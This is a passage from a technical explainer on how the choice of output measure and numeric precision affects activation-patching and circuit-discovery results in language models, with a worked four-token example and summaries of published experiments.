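When an intervention changes the logits by much less than one rounding step, most logits round to the same value in both runs, so the rounding errors are not independent, but the computed L2 is still wrong. If every logit changes by 0.01 and the step is 0.5, about one rounded logit in 50 changes by a full step and the rest don't change. The computed L2 is about 16 instead of 2.2.

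Rounding error can make up most of a measured difference. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) measured activation differences in merged models and found that repeating the calculation in FP32 reduced them to 14–23% of their BF16 values.

Centring the unembedding matrix in advance avoids this loss of precision, because it keeps the offset out of the stored logits.

### Cosine distance

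The usual formula for cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity, which is close to 1 for similar outputs. Just below 1, the gap between adjacent floating-point numbers is 6 × 10⁻⁸ in FP32, 0.0005 in FP16 and 0.004 in BF16. Any distance smaller than half this gap becomes zero because the similarity rounds to 1. In the earlier example with an offset of 110, the raw cosine distance was only 0.0007, so code that calculates it in BF16 would return zero.

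To avoid the cancellation, we can divide each centred vector by its length and use

cosine distance = ½ × (L2 distance between the two unit vectors)²

### Logit difference and accuracy

Logit difference uses only two logits, so rounding errors don't build up over the vocabulary. Its resolution still depends on the spacing between the values a format can store. In the milk sentence, "Mary" has a logit of 18.09, which BF16 stores as 18.125 because its values near 18 are 0.125 apart. A head that raises the logit by 0.09 appears to do nothing, while one that raises it by 0.10 appears to raise it by 0.125. In FP32, the spacing near 18 is only about 0.000002.

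Averaging over many prompts reduces the error in logit difference because errors in opposite directions tend to cancel. L2 squares the errors, so averaging doesn't remove them.

Rounding can also create ties for the top token, which affects accuracy. In the *FoAViS* image classifier, whose logits had grown very large, 10–25% of the probability maps had a tied maximum in BF16, and FP32 avoided the problem.

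### Masks and underflow

If even one token is masked to minus infinity in both runs, the computed L2 distance is NaN (not a number). kl_div also returns NaN when both outputs are given as log-probabilities and the reference contains minus infinity, although a token with zero reference probability should contribute nothing.

Extreme logits can also break otherwise careful code. In *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026), Maaz found that such logits could make Barron and colleagues' first published code return NaN gradients. Replacing one step with log1p fixed the error, and Barron and colleagues corrected their paper.

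Underflow occurs when a number is too small for the format and becomes zero. The smallest positive FP16 number is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, and many tokens in a large vocabulary have lower probabilities. About 38% of the FP16 probabilities in the Qwen experiment became zero. PyTorch's categorical KL function treated the corresponding tokens as impossible and returned infinity for at least 97% of predictions from the two 8-bit models.

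### Noise from running the model

A model can produce different outputs for the same text if the calculations happen in a different order. Yang and colleagues compared Qwen's predictions when it processed a text all at once with its predictions when it processed the text one token at a time. The KL divergence between them was 8 × 10⁻¹¹ in FP32, 2 × 10⁻⁵ in FP16 and 0.001 in BF16. In BF16, the top token differed at 1.9% of positions.

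Changing the number of prompts in a batch can have a similar effect. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) found that this changed activations about an eighth as much in FP16 as in BF16. In FP32 on one type of GPU, batch size did not change Llama's or Qwen's activations at the end of the prompt. If the clean and patched runs use different batch sizes or attention code, part of the measured effect may be this kind of noise.

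### A computing recipe

1. Run the model in FP32 if possible, with the same batch size and attention code for every run.
2. Centre the unembedding matrix before the run, unless the model caps its logits.
3. Save the final logits, after any cap, instead of the probabilities.
4. Remove padding and masked tokens, then convert the logits to FP64.
5. Compute KL with the logit method above, or with the ordinary formula if tiny effects don't matter. Centre the logits for L2 and cosine.
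6. Save the results in at least FP32. Don't set negative KL values to zero, because they are a warning that nearby positive values may also be wrong.
7. Compare two runs without any intervention, changing only the batch size. Don't rank components whose effects are no larger than this difference.

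## Can the choice of measure reverse a ranking of components?

Yes, in the example below, raw L2 and KL divergence rank five components in exactly opposite orders. Centring the logits corrects the position of only one component.

### Five components and four tokens

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four tokens: "Mary" (the correct answer), "John" (the wrong one), "the", and a rare token that almost never fits. On one prompt, their logits are 3, 1, 0 and −8. Removing each of five components, one at a time, changes the logits as follows.

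- Removing A adds 5 to every logit.
- Removing B adds 6 to the rare token's logit.
- Removing C takes 1 from "Mary" and gives 1 to "John".
- Removing D takes 2 from both names.
- Removing E halves every logit.

The components themselves do the opposite. For example, D normally raises both names by 2.

| Component removed | New logits | "Mary" | "John" | "the" | Rare token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
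| None | 3, 1, 0, −8 | 84.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% | 0.001% |
| A | 8, 6, 5, −3 | 84.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% | 0.001% |
| B | 3, 1, 0, −2 | 83.9% | 11.4% | 4.2% | 0.57% |
| C | 2, 2, 0, −8 | 46.8% | 46.8% | 6.3% | 0.002% |
| D | 1, −1, 0, −8 | 66.5% | 9.0% | 24.5% | 0.008% |
| E | 1.5, 0.5, 0, −4 | 62.7% | 23.1% | 14.0% | 0.26% |

### Two opposite rankings

For example, component C's logit changes, d, are −1, 1, 0 and 0. Their squares add up to 2, so raw L2 is √2, or about 1.41. Their mean is zero, so centred L2 is the same.

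For KL, we take averages weighted by the original probabilities. The average change E_p[d] is −0.844 + 0.114 = −0.730. The average of exp(d) is 0.663, and its logarithm is −0.411. KL is this logarithm minus the average change, −0.411 + 0.730, which is 0.318 when calculated from the unrounded values.

The next table gives the same steps for all five components. With four tokens, raw L2 squared equals centred L2 squared plus four times the square of the mean change.

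| Component | Mean change | Raw L2 squared | Centred L2 squared | E_p[d] | log E_p[exp(d)] | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 100 | 0 | 5.0000 | 5.0000 | 0 |
| B | 1.5 | 36 | 27 | 0.0001 | 0.0057 | 0.0056 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2 | −0.7296 | −0.4112 | 0.3184 |
| D | −1 | 8 | 4 | −1.9160 | −1.7622 | 0.1538 |
| E | 0.5 | 18.5 | 17.5 | −1.3227 | −1.2029 | 0.1198 |

These are the resulting scores, with the answer scores shown as the value after removal minus the value before:

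| Measure | A | B | C | D | E | Ranking by size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw L2 | 10.00 | 6.00 | 1.41 | 2.83 | 4.30 | A, B, E, D, C |
| KL divergence | 0 | 0.006 | 0.318 | 0.154 | 0.120 | C, D, E, B, A |
| Centred L2 | 0 | 5.20 | 1.41 | 2.00 | 4.18 | B, E, D, C, A |
| Raw cosine distance | 0.458 | 0.192 | 0.014 | 0.056 | 0 | A, B, D, C, E |
| Logit difference | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −1 | C, E, then A, B and D tied |
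| Probability of "Mary" | 0 | −0.005 | −0.375 | −0.179 | −0.217 | C, E, D, B, A |

Raw L2 and KL rank all ten pairs of components in opposite order. Intervening on the component that raw L2 ranks highest has no effect on the prediction, while intervening on the one it ranks lowest makes the two names equally likely.

Putting the reference output second in KL doesn't change the ranking. The values for A to E become 0, 0.028, 0.411, 0.252 and 0.157.

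### A: the common shift

Removing A adds 5 to every logit, which changes no probability, so A should score zero. Raw L2 distance gives A a score of 10 because it counts the shift once for each token. Raw cosine distance also ranks A first, because the shift changes the logit vector's direction.

Centring solves this problem. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), which studies how later components make up for an ablated one, centres the logits at every position for this reason.

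Stolfo and colleagues use the same idea to search for entropy neurons. They look for neurons that have large output weights but, like A, directly change every token's logit by nearly the same amount.

Removing B, D or E also changes the mean logit. This shift makes up half of D's squared L2 distance, a quarter of B's and about 5% of E's. Subtracting it changes their scores but not their order.

### B: the rare token

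Removing B makes the rare token about 400 times as likely. Centred L2 ranks B first, even though the model would still produce that token only once in about 177 samples.

*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* explains this kind of disagreement by rewriting both measures as sums over pairs of tokens. Let g be the change in a pair's logit difference, so that g = d(t) − d(s) for tokens t and s. Then

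(centred L2)² = (1/V) Σ g²

2 · KL ≈ Σ p(t)p(s) g²

with each sum running over all pairs. The second formula holds for small changes. Centred L2 gives every pair the same weight, while KL weights a pair by the product of its two probabilities.

Four tokens form six pairs, and each has a weight of 0.25 in centred L2. In KL, the pair "Mary" and "John" has a weight of 0.096, while the three pairs that include the rare token have a combined weight of 0.000014. Removing B changes only those three pairs.

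Moving C's changes to other tokens shows the effect of the weights. If removing a component lowered the logit of "the" by 1 and raised the rare token's logit by 1, centred L2 would still be 1.41, but KL would be 0.015 instead of 0.318, about 21 times smaller.

Lowering the rare token's starting logit can make the KL from removing B arbitrarily small without changing the centred L2 distance. If that logit started at −20 instead of −8, the L2 distance would still be 5.20, but KL would fall to about 0.00000003. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves the related result that two models can be arbitrarily close in KL and still have dissimilar representations.

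The two bounds that Nielsen and colleagues proved are far too loose to rule out a reversal. For B, they allow KL to be as high as 13.5 and centred L2 as high as about 440.

### E: the change of scale

Removing E doesn't change how the model ranks the tokens, but it makes the model less certain. The entropy of the prediction rises from 0.52 to 0.92 nats, and the logit difference between the names falls from 2 to 1. Cosine distance ignores the change of scale, so it ranks E last, below even A.

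L2 has the opposite fault. Halving the logits moves the rare token's logit the most, from −8 to −4, and pairs that include this token account for 95% of E's squared centred L2 distance. Dropping the token from the vocabulary would reduce E's centred L2 from 4.18 to 1.08, but its KL only from 0.120 to 0.117. The rare token therefore causes most of L2's disagreement with KL over E, just as it causes their disagreement over B.

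Entropy neurons are the closest real counterpart, although removing one usually makes the model more confident, not less. When Stolfo and colleagues ablated neurons in the last layer of LLaMA2 7B, they found a group whose removal changed the entropy of the model's output but rarely changed the top token.

Ordinary attention heads also affect the scale somewhat. Baroni and colleagues measured each head's direct effect on the correct token's logit in GPT-2 small, first with the final layer norm free to change its scale and then with the scale fixed. On average, the two results differed by 49% of the average effect. In a version of the model without layer norm, the difference was zero. A real head may therefore combine an effect like C's with a smaller one like E's.

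### D: the boost to both names

Removing D lowers both names' logits equally. Their logit difference stays at 2, so D has no effect by that measure. But the probability of "the" rises from 4% to 24%, and D ranks second by KL.

We can see why the two measures disagree by splitting KL with the grouping formula given earlier. One part comes from the choice between "Mary" and "John", and the other from everything else.

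| Component | KL from the choice between the names | KL from everything else |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.006 |
| C | 0.314 | 0.004 |
| D | 0 | 0.154 |
| E | 0.064 | 0.055 |

(Some rows don't add up exactly to the KL values above because of rounding.)

The first column is zero for the same three components that leave the logit difference unchanged. Nearly all of C's effect is on the choice between the names. D has no effect on that choice, but it does affect whether the model names anyone at all.

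Zhang and Nanda consider a hypothetical head like D, which boosts every name that is a single token. They argue that such a head is important but doesn't belong in the IOI circuit, so they consider it an advantage that logit difference excludes it. I agree if the circuit is meant to explain how the model picks the right name. But for a study of how the model predicts that a name should come next, D is the main finding, and logit difference would miss it.

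The order of D and E is the least certain part of the KL ranking. E ranks above D by answer probability and also by total variation, where the values are 0.217 and 0.203. KL ranks D higher because removing D lowers the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, whereas removing E raises the probability of "John" and so preserves more of the original prediction.

### What centring repairs

Raw L2 ranks the components A, B, E, D, C, and centred L2 ranks them B, E, D, C, A. Centring moves A from first place to last, where KL also ranks it, and leaves the other four in the same order. The four pairwise comparisons that involve A now agree with KL, but the other six are still reversed.

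Centring the logits before computing cosine distance also reduces A's distance to zero, while E's remains zero. The distances for B, C and D become 0.072, 0.014 and 0.020, so B now ranks first.

To rank B correctly, a measure must account for the tokens' probabilities. The small-change approximation to KL does this and gives 0, 0.0003, 0.213, 0.081 and 0.089 for A to E, which correctly puts B next to last. But these changes are too large for the approximation to be accurate. It understates B's KL about 22-fold and puts E above D, so the exact formula is safer.

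### What the example proves

One example is enough to prove that raw L2 and KL can rank components in opposite orders, even on a single prompt and with exact arithmetic. A high rank under raw L2 therefore doesn't guarantee any particular rank under KL. The same is true of centred L2, except for components that score zero, since centred L2 and KL are both zero only when the prediction stays the same.

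The example doesn't show how often rankings reverse in real models. I chose the numbers to produce a complete reversal, and whether it is complete depends partly on their size. If every logit change were a quarter as large, E's KL would be 0.0060 and D's would be 0.0059, so KL and L2 would rank D and E in the same order. The other nine pairs would still be reversed.

Real components act through the residual stream, so they have less freedom than these five and usually can't raise one rare token's logit by 6 without changing any others. This could make measures disagree less about real components, but it doesn't rule out disagreement. In ten language models, *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* found changes that moved the logits less than random changes of the same length but altered the prediction several times as much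 on average.

The example also concerns components removed one at a time. Heimersheim and Nanda expect the choice of measure to matter less when researchers test a complete circuit, because that question is closer to a yes-or-no one.

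## What have experiments found when the measure was changed?

In experiments on real models, changing the output measure usually doesn't change which components rank as strongest. The results vary more for weaker and negative components, and in one study the choice of measure changed which part of the prompt seemed to matter most. The method of corrupting or ablating the model often affects the results at least as much as the choice of measure.

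### Where GPT-2 XL recalls facts

Zhang and Nanda made an early systematic comparison of measures in 2023. In one experiment, they re-examined the claim by Meng and colleagues that GPT-2 XL retrieves a fact mainly in its MLP layers, at the last token of the subject.

The experiment used 145 pairs of prompts with equal numbers of tokens, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". The corrupted run used either the other prompt in the pair or the original prompt with noise added to the subject, as Meng and colleagues had done. The experiment then restored the clean outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at one token position, and repeated this across positions and layers.

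The table gives the total effect at the last subject token divided by the total effect at the middle subject tokens.

| Corruption | Answer probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Other prompt in the pair | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Random noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise, the last subject token mattered more than the middle tokens by answer probability, but less by logit difference. With the other prompt, the last token's effect was more than four times as large as the middle tokens' by probability, but only 22% larger by logit difference. The last token also looked more important by probability than by logit difference when Zhang and Nanda restored three or ten layers at a time, and when they tested GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model.

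Meng and colleagues had also used answer probability, so their evidence for the last subject token would have looked weaker with logit difference.

The nonlinear relation between logits and probability may explain the gap, though Zhang and Nanda did not test this. Suppose corruption leaves the answer with a probability of 0.2%. Raising its logit by 2 adds 1.3 percentage points, while raising it by 4 adds 9.7. An effect twice as large in logits is then more than seven times as large in probability, so measuring in probability exaggerates the lead of the position with the largest effect.

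### Which heads each measure finds

Zhang and Nanda also compared measures on IOI in GPT-2 small. They corrupted only the second mention of the giver, either by replacing it with the receiver's name or by adding noise to its embedding. They then restored one attention head at a time, averaged its effect over 500 prompts, and counted the head as important if that average was more than two standard deviations from the mean for all heads.

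| Corruption | Measure | Heads that help | Heads that harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name replaced | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Name replaced | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Name replaced | Answer probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
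| Noise | Answer probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

When the name was replaced, all three measures found the same five helpful heads, including three of the four S-inhibition heads and one of the three name movers. They differed only on the negative head 11.10, which answer probability missed.

The measures agreed less under noise. Only logit difference detected head 9.9, a name mover. Head 0.10 appeared harmful under both KL and answer probability, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps by detecting the repeated name. Its effect was also negative under logit difference, but too small to reach the threshold.

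### The floor under answer probability

Measuring answer probability did not reveal head 11.10 because a probability cannot fall below zero. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the name, the average probability of the original answer dropped to 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower that average by at most another 0.03.

The heads' effects had a mean of 0.003 and a standard deviation of 0.015, so a head counted as harmful only if it lowered the answer's probability by at least 0.027. Head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022. To reach the threshold, it would have had to lower the probability to about 0.003. With noise, the answer's average probability was 0.13, so both negative heads could lower it by more.

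To test this explanation, Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names in the prompt with unrelated ones, so that "John and Mary … John" became "Alice and Bob … Carol". The original answer's probability fell to 0.0005. They could no longer detect either negative head using answer probability, but they still detected both using logit difference. Logits have no lower limit, so a head can keep lowering the answer's logit when the answer's probability is already close to zero.

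The floor on probability is a problem when restoring components in a corrupted run. On clean IOI prompts, the answer's average probability was 0.48, so it could rise substantially if a negative head were removed.

KL can miss negative heads too. In another experiment, Zhang and Nanda replaced the first mentions of both names with unrelated names but kept the second mention of the giver. Using logit difference, they found all three name movers and both negative heads. Using KL, they found the three name movers but neither negative head, and using answer probability, they found only name mover 9.9.

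A floor can't explain the KL result, because KL keeps growing as the answer's probability approaches zero. The detection rule may partly explain it. A few large positive effects increase the standard deviation, so a moderate negative effect can fall within the threshold.

### Years, code and arithmetic

Zhang and Nanda repeated the comparison on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17", which GPT-2 small should complete with an ending above 45. They corrupted the prompts by changing the first year's ending to 01.

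All three measures found heads 7.10, 8.11 and 9.1. KL and logit difference also found 6.9. Only logit difference found 10.4, and only KL classed 10.7 as harmful.

Their logit difference for this task is the summed logits of the later endings minus the summed logits of the earlier ones. The two groups usually differ in size, so adding the same constant to every logit can change this score, as with the verb sums described earlier. Some of the disagreement about weaker heads could come from such shifts.

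With noise, head 6.1 was harmful by logit difference but helpful by both KL and answer probability. But this is weak evidence about the measures, because the results with noise on this task were scattered and had little in common with the known circuit.

When the task was completing Python documentation, all three measures found heads 3.0 and 3.6 at the last position. Earlier work had identified these as the heads that copy the answer. When a variable name was replaced, KL found one more head at that position, and logit difference found two more. Logit difference also found three heads at the position of the variable name.

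Another experiment, on arithmetic in GPT-J, used a measure from earlier work that divides by probabilities:

½ [ (p_patched(c) − p_corrupted(c)) / p_corrupted(c) + (p_corrupted(w) − p_patched(w)) / p_patched(w) ]

Here c and w are the correct answers to the clean and corrupted problems, respectively. When Zhang and Nanda changed the numbers in the problem, this measure produced an extremely sharp peak across the MLP layers. They traced the peak to the first fraction, whose denominator was usually tiny. For example, a rise of 9.9 percentage points makes that fraction 99 if the probability starts at 0.1%, but only 0.99 if it starts at 10%.

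### Using the measure to search for a circuit

A measure can matter more when it guides a search, because each decision affects later ones. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC, their edge-deletion algorithm, with KL and again with each task's own score (logit difference or, for comparing years, a difference of probabilities). They did the same with Subnetwork Probing, which learns which parts of the model to keep.

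They scored each method by how well it separated the edges of the published circuit from the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The last column uses KL but replaces the deleted activations with zeros instead of activations from corrupted prompts.

| Task | Method | KL | Task score | KL with zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | ACDC | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.539 |
| IOI | Subnetwork Probing | 0.823 | 0.707 | 0.486 |
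| Comparing years | ACDC | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.701 |
| Comparing years | Subnetwork Probing | 0.806 | 0.812 | 0.163 |
| Python documentation | ACDC | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.906 |
| Python documentation | Subnetwork Probing | 0.937 | 0.942 | 0.428 |

Switching from KL to the task score made ACDC much worse on two tasks and barely changed it on the third. Subnetwork Probing got clearly worse only on IOI. A third method, which ranks components by their gradients, did slightly better with the task score on all three tasks.

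ACDC's deletion rule explains much of its trouble with task scores. ACDC deletes an edge unless the deletion lowers the score by more than a threshold, so it always deletes an edge that harms the task. On IOI, some small circuits reached a logit difference above 15, compared with 4.11 for the full model. The search did not find the negative heads at any threshold.

KL did only slightly better at finding the negative heads. At a moderate threshold, the KL search kept nine heads, all from the published IOI circuit, but none were negative. It found the negative heads only at a very low threshold, where it kept 443 edges and several heads that Wang and colleagues had not reported.

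Conmy and colleagues tried two ways of fixing logit difference:

- They kept the circuit's logit difference close to the full model's. This was unstable, and the logit difference of the circuit ranged from 1.5 to 5.0 in a single run.
- They kept every edge whose deletion changed the logit difference substantially in either direction. On IOI, this did even worse than the original rule.

KL's advantage on IOI therefore can't come only from treating increases and decreases alike. It may help that KL also covers the other tokens.

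The published circuits are an imperfect standard, since they probably contain unnecessary edges and omit some important ones. Still, KL recovered them better on IOI and comparing years, even though the researchers who found them mostly used task scores.

### Scoring finished circuits

The measures agree better when researchers use them to compare circuits that already exist. Conmy and colleagues report both KL and logit difference for five circuits that complete Python documentation:

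| Circuit | Edges | KL from full model | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Found with KL, low threshold | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Found with logit difference | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Published heads, all their connections | 464 | 0.83 | −0.62 |
| Published circuit | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| Found with KL, high threshold | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |

KL and logit difference rank the five circuits in the same order. They differ only in how they rank the full model, which the 258-edge circuit beats on logit difference. This fits Heimersheim and Nanda's expectation about tests of complete circuits. The published circuit has a negative logit difference, so a circuit that closely resembles it won't necessarily perform well on the task.

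*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* makes a much larger comparison. The researchers ran each circuit once on a set of prompts and scored the same outputs with KL, logit difference and probability difference. They then measured how often each circuit matched the full model's answer on new prompts. For the task of comparing years, they instead checked whether the answer was a valid later year. They counted an error when a measure scored the worse of two equal-sized circuits as better.

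| Pairs of circuits | KL | Logit difference | Probability difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by four search methods, four language-model tasks | 18.0% | 16.4% | 17.6% |
| Edited versions of known circuits, fourteen tasks | 3.7% | 6.1% | 5.2% |

The error rates are close, and neither KL nor logit difference is better in both rows. Ten of the fourteen tasks in the second row are for small models with known circuits.

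The measures have similar error rates but often make different errors. For the circuits found by search on the four language-model tasks, the researchers made 15,948 comparisons across three ablation methods. All three measures ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of them, or 8.5%. KL's error rates imply that it made about 4,600 errors, so the other two measures were both wrong in only about 30% of those cases. Checking all three measures would still miss the errors they share.

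The standard for these errors is also a choice of measure. It counts only whether the top answer matches, so it can class KL as wrong for ranking a circuit higher when that circuit better reproduces the rest of the prediction. The results show how well each measure predicts matching answers, and another standard could rank the measures differently.

### Agreement with a measure inside the model

Measures can agree even when they are computed from different parts of the model. *Weight Patching* (2026) looks for the heads and neurons that control how a model follows instructions. Its main measure is the similarity between an internal activation and a reference vector. The researchers repeated the search with KL over the whole vocabulary and compared the top 20 heads and top 200 neurons from the two searches.

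The same heads and neurons were influential under both measures, and the important components were distributed almost identically across layers. This is good evidence that the main result doesn't depend on the internal measure. The evidence is weaker for components with small effects, where results differed most between measures in Zhang and Nanda's experiments.

### Comparisons with cosine and L2

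*Understanding Layer Patching in Model Size Interpolation* (2026) combines layers from a student model and a larger teacher to make models of intermediate size. The researchers compared three versions of the algorithm that chooses the layers, which used KL, cosine similarity at the last layer, or perplexity.

KL and perplexity both produced significantly better models than cosine. Perplexity came close to KL on classification tasks, but KL gave the most consistent results, especially on text generation. The researchers expected KL and perplexity to behave alike, because a strong teacher's predictions are close to the real text.

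This result fits the earlier findings that cosine is a poor guide to which layers matter and that centred L2 can rise while compressed predictions improve. But those studies changed weights, removed layers or combined models. None of the activation-patching studies here ranks the same components by both KL and L2, centred or uncentred, or by both KL and cosine on the final logits, so they do not show how often the reversals in the four-token example occur in practice.

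In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) ablated each of Pythia-1B's 144 heads and MLP layers on a task where the model must close nested brackets, and scored each ablation with six output measures. These were KL and cross-entropy over the whole vocabulary, KL and cross-entropy over the four closing brackets alone, the logit difference between the right closing bracket and a wrong one, and accuracy. They did not use L2 or cosine.

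However, they compared each measure with an estimate of how tightly the task constrains a component's weights, not with the other measures. KL over the whole vocabulary had a rank correlation of 0.64 with this estimate. Another measure could have the same correlation with the estimate, and its correlation with KL could still be anywhere from −0.18 to 1.

The bracket task also shows how much the result depends on which tokens a measure includes. Pythia-1B gave the correct closing bracket the highest logit of all tokens at 59.5% of positions, and the highest logit of the four closing brackets at 86.0%. When all tokens were counted, about three quarters of its errors were opening brackets, which were also legal at most positions. A component that raises the logits of all four closing brackets equally, as component D did for both names in the four-token example, can change only the first percentage.

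### How much the ablation method matters

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* found that changing the ablation method affected the error rate much more than changing the measure did. When activations outside the circuit were replaced with activations from other prompts, the three measures' error rates on the four language-model tasks were within two percentage points of one another. With KL as the measure, the error rate rose from 18.0% with this method to 27.6% with average activations and 41.2% with zeros.

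The worst method depended on the task. The next table shows KL's error rates for edited versions of two known circuits.

| Task | Activations from other prompts | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Comparing years | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |

The researchers argue that these errors arise because the circuit's components still receive input from the rest of the model, and replacing those inputs can make a good circuit behave badly. To test this, they took 100 pairs in which the worse circuit had the lower KL and restored some of the original activations outside both circuits. In 96 of the pairs, the better circuit then had the lower KL, including on new prompts.

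Trying up to 50 sets of activations for each pair made success more likely, and the restored activations may have supplied information that the circuit could not compute itself. But the measure and the circuits stayed the same, so the ablation must have contributed to the original errors.

Conmy and colleagues found a similar pattern. In five of the six rows of their comparison, replacing activations with zeros reduced the score more than switching from KL to the task score did. The exception was ACDC on the task of comparing years, where changing the measure had the larger effect.

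Miller and colleagues also found that a circuit's faithfulness score changes with the ablation method. *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that patching in a component's whole activation from another prompt avoids this choice, but the researcher still has to choose the other prompt.

The choice of which names to replace can greatly affect which heads an experiment finds. In Zhang and Nanda's IOI experiments with logit difference, replacing the second mention of the giver revealed mainly S-inhibition heads, while replacing the first mentions of both names revealed the name movers instead. Only one helpful head, 9.9, appeared in both results.

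Adding noise and replacing text also gave different results, whichever measure was used. For factual recall, the peak effect in the middle MLP layers at the last subject token was two to five times as high with noise as with replaced text. Restoring several neighbouring layers together raised the peak further. When noise was used and answer probability was the measure, this joint peak was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the layers' separate effects.

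Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's usual mechanisms. On clean IOI prompts, the name mover heads gave 58% of their attention to the receiver's name. With noise, they gave 26% to the receiver's name and 21% to the giver's. Restoring the outputs of the S-inhibition heads fully recovered the logit difference when the researchers had replaced the name, but recovered only 49% when they had added noise.

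In their factual recall experiment, the choice of measure had more influence than the choice between the other prompt and noise. Switching from answer probability to logit difference reduced the ratio between token positions by a factor of 3.5 with the other prompt and 2.3 with noise. Switching from the other prompt to noise reduced it by a factor of 2.5 for answer probability and 1.6 for logit difference.

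### How much the prompts matter

Two searches with the same measure can also give different circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Méloux and colleagues (2025) that gradient-based scores differ greatly between inputs. It then tests how much the choice of prompts affects ACDC.

In their main task, the model had to copy a token from earlier in a sequence. They used four sets of tokens that differed in how often the tokens occurred in the training data, plus a mixed set. For each of these five sets, they ran ACDC three times on each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

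Circuits for common and rare tokens contained different edges, and so did circuits from repeated runs with the same set. But edges found only in one set's circuits also helped with the other sets. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most sets recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues conclude that several different circuits can carry out the same computation, and that each search finds one of them.

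A search with a new measure may therefore find a different circuit even if both circuits describe the same mechanism. To test whether the measure caused the difference, researchers could repeat the search several times with each measure and check whether circuits found with one also score well on the other.

Makou and colleagues also found that the rule for running a circuit can matter more than any of these choices. Some evaluations keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, while others keep only the connections the search selected. Keeping every connection raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

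The type of text affects rankings too. Ji and colleagues used KL to rank Pythia-1B's components on artificial strings of brackets and again on brackets in natural text. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.67 under zero ablation and 0.59 under mean ablation. Some of the difference may be sampling error, because the natural text contained only 177 scored positions, compared with 5,493 in the artificial strings.

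Such variation makes small differences between measures hard to interpret. Conmy and colleagues used 50 prompts from a single template for IOI. A fall from 0.869 to 0.589 is probably too large to be explained by the choice of prompts. But on Python documentation, Subnetwork Probing scored 0.937 with KL and 0.942 with the task score, and a different set of prompts could easily reverse that order.
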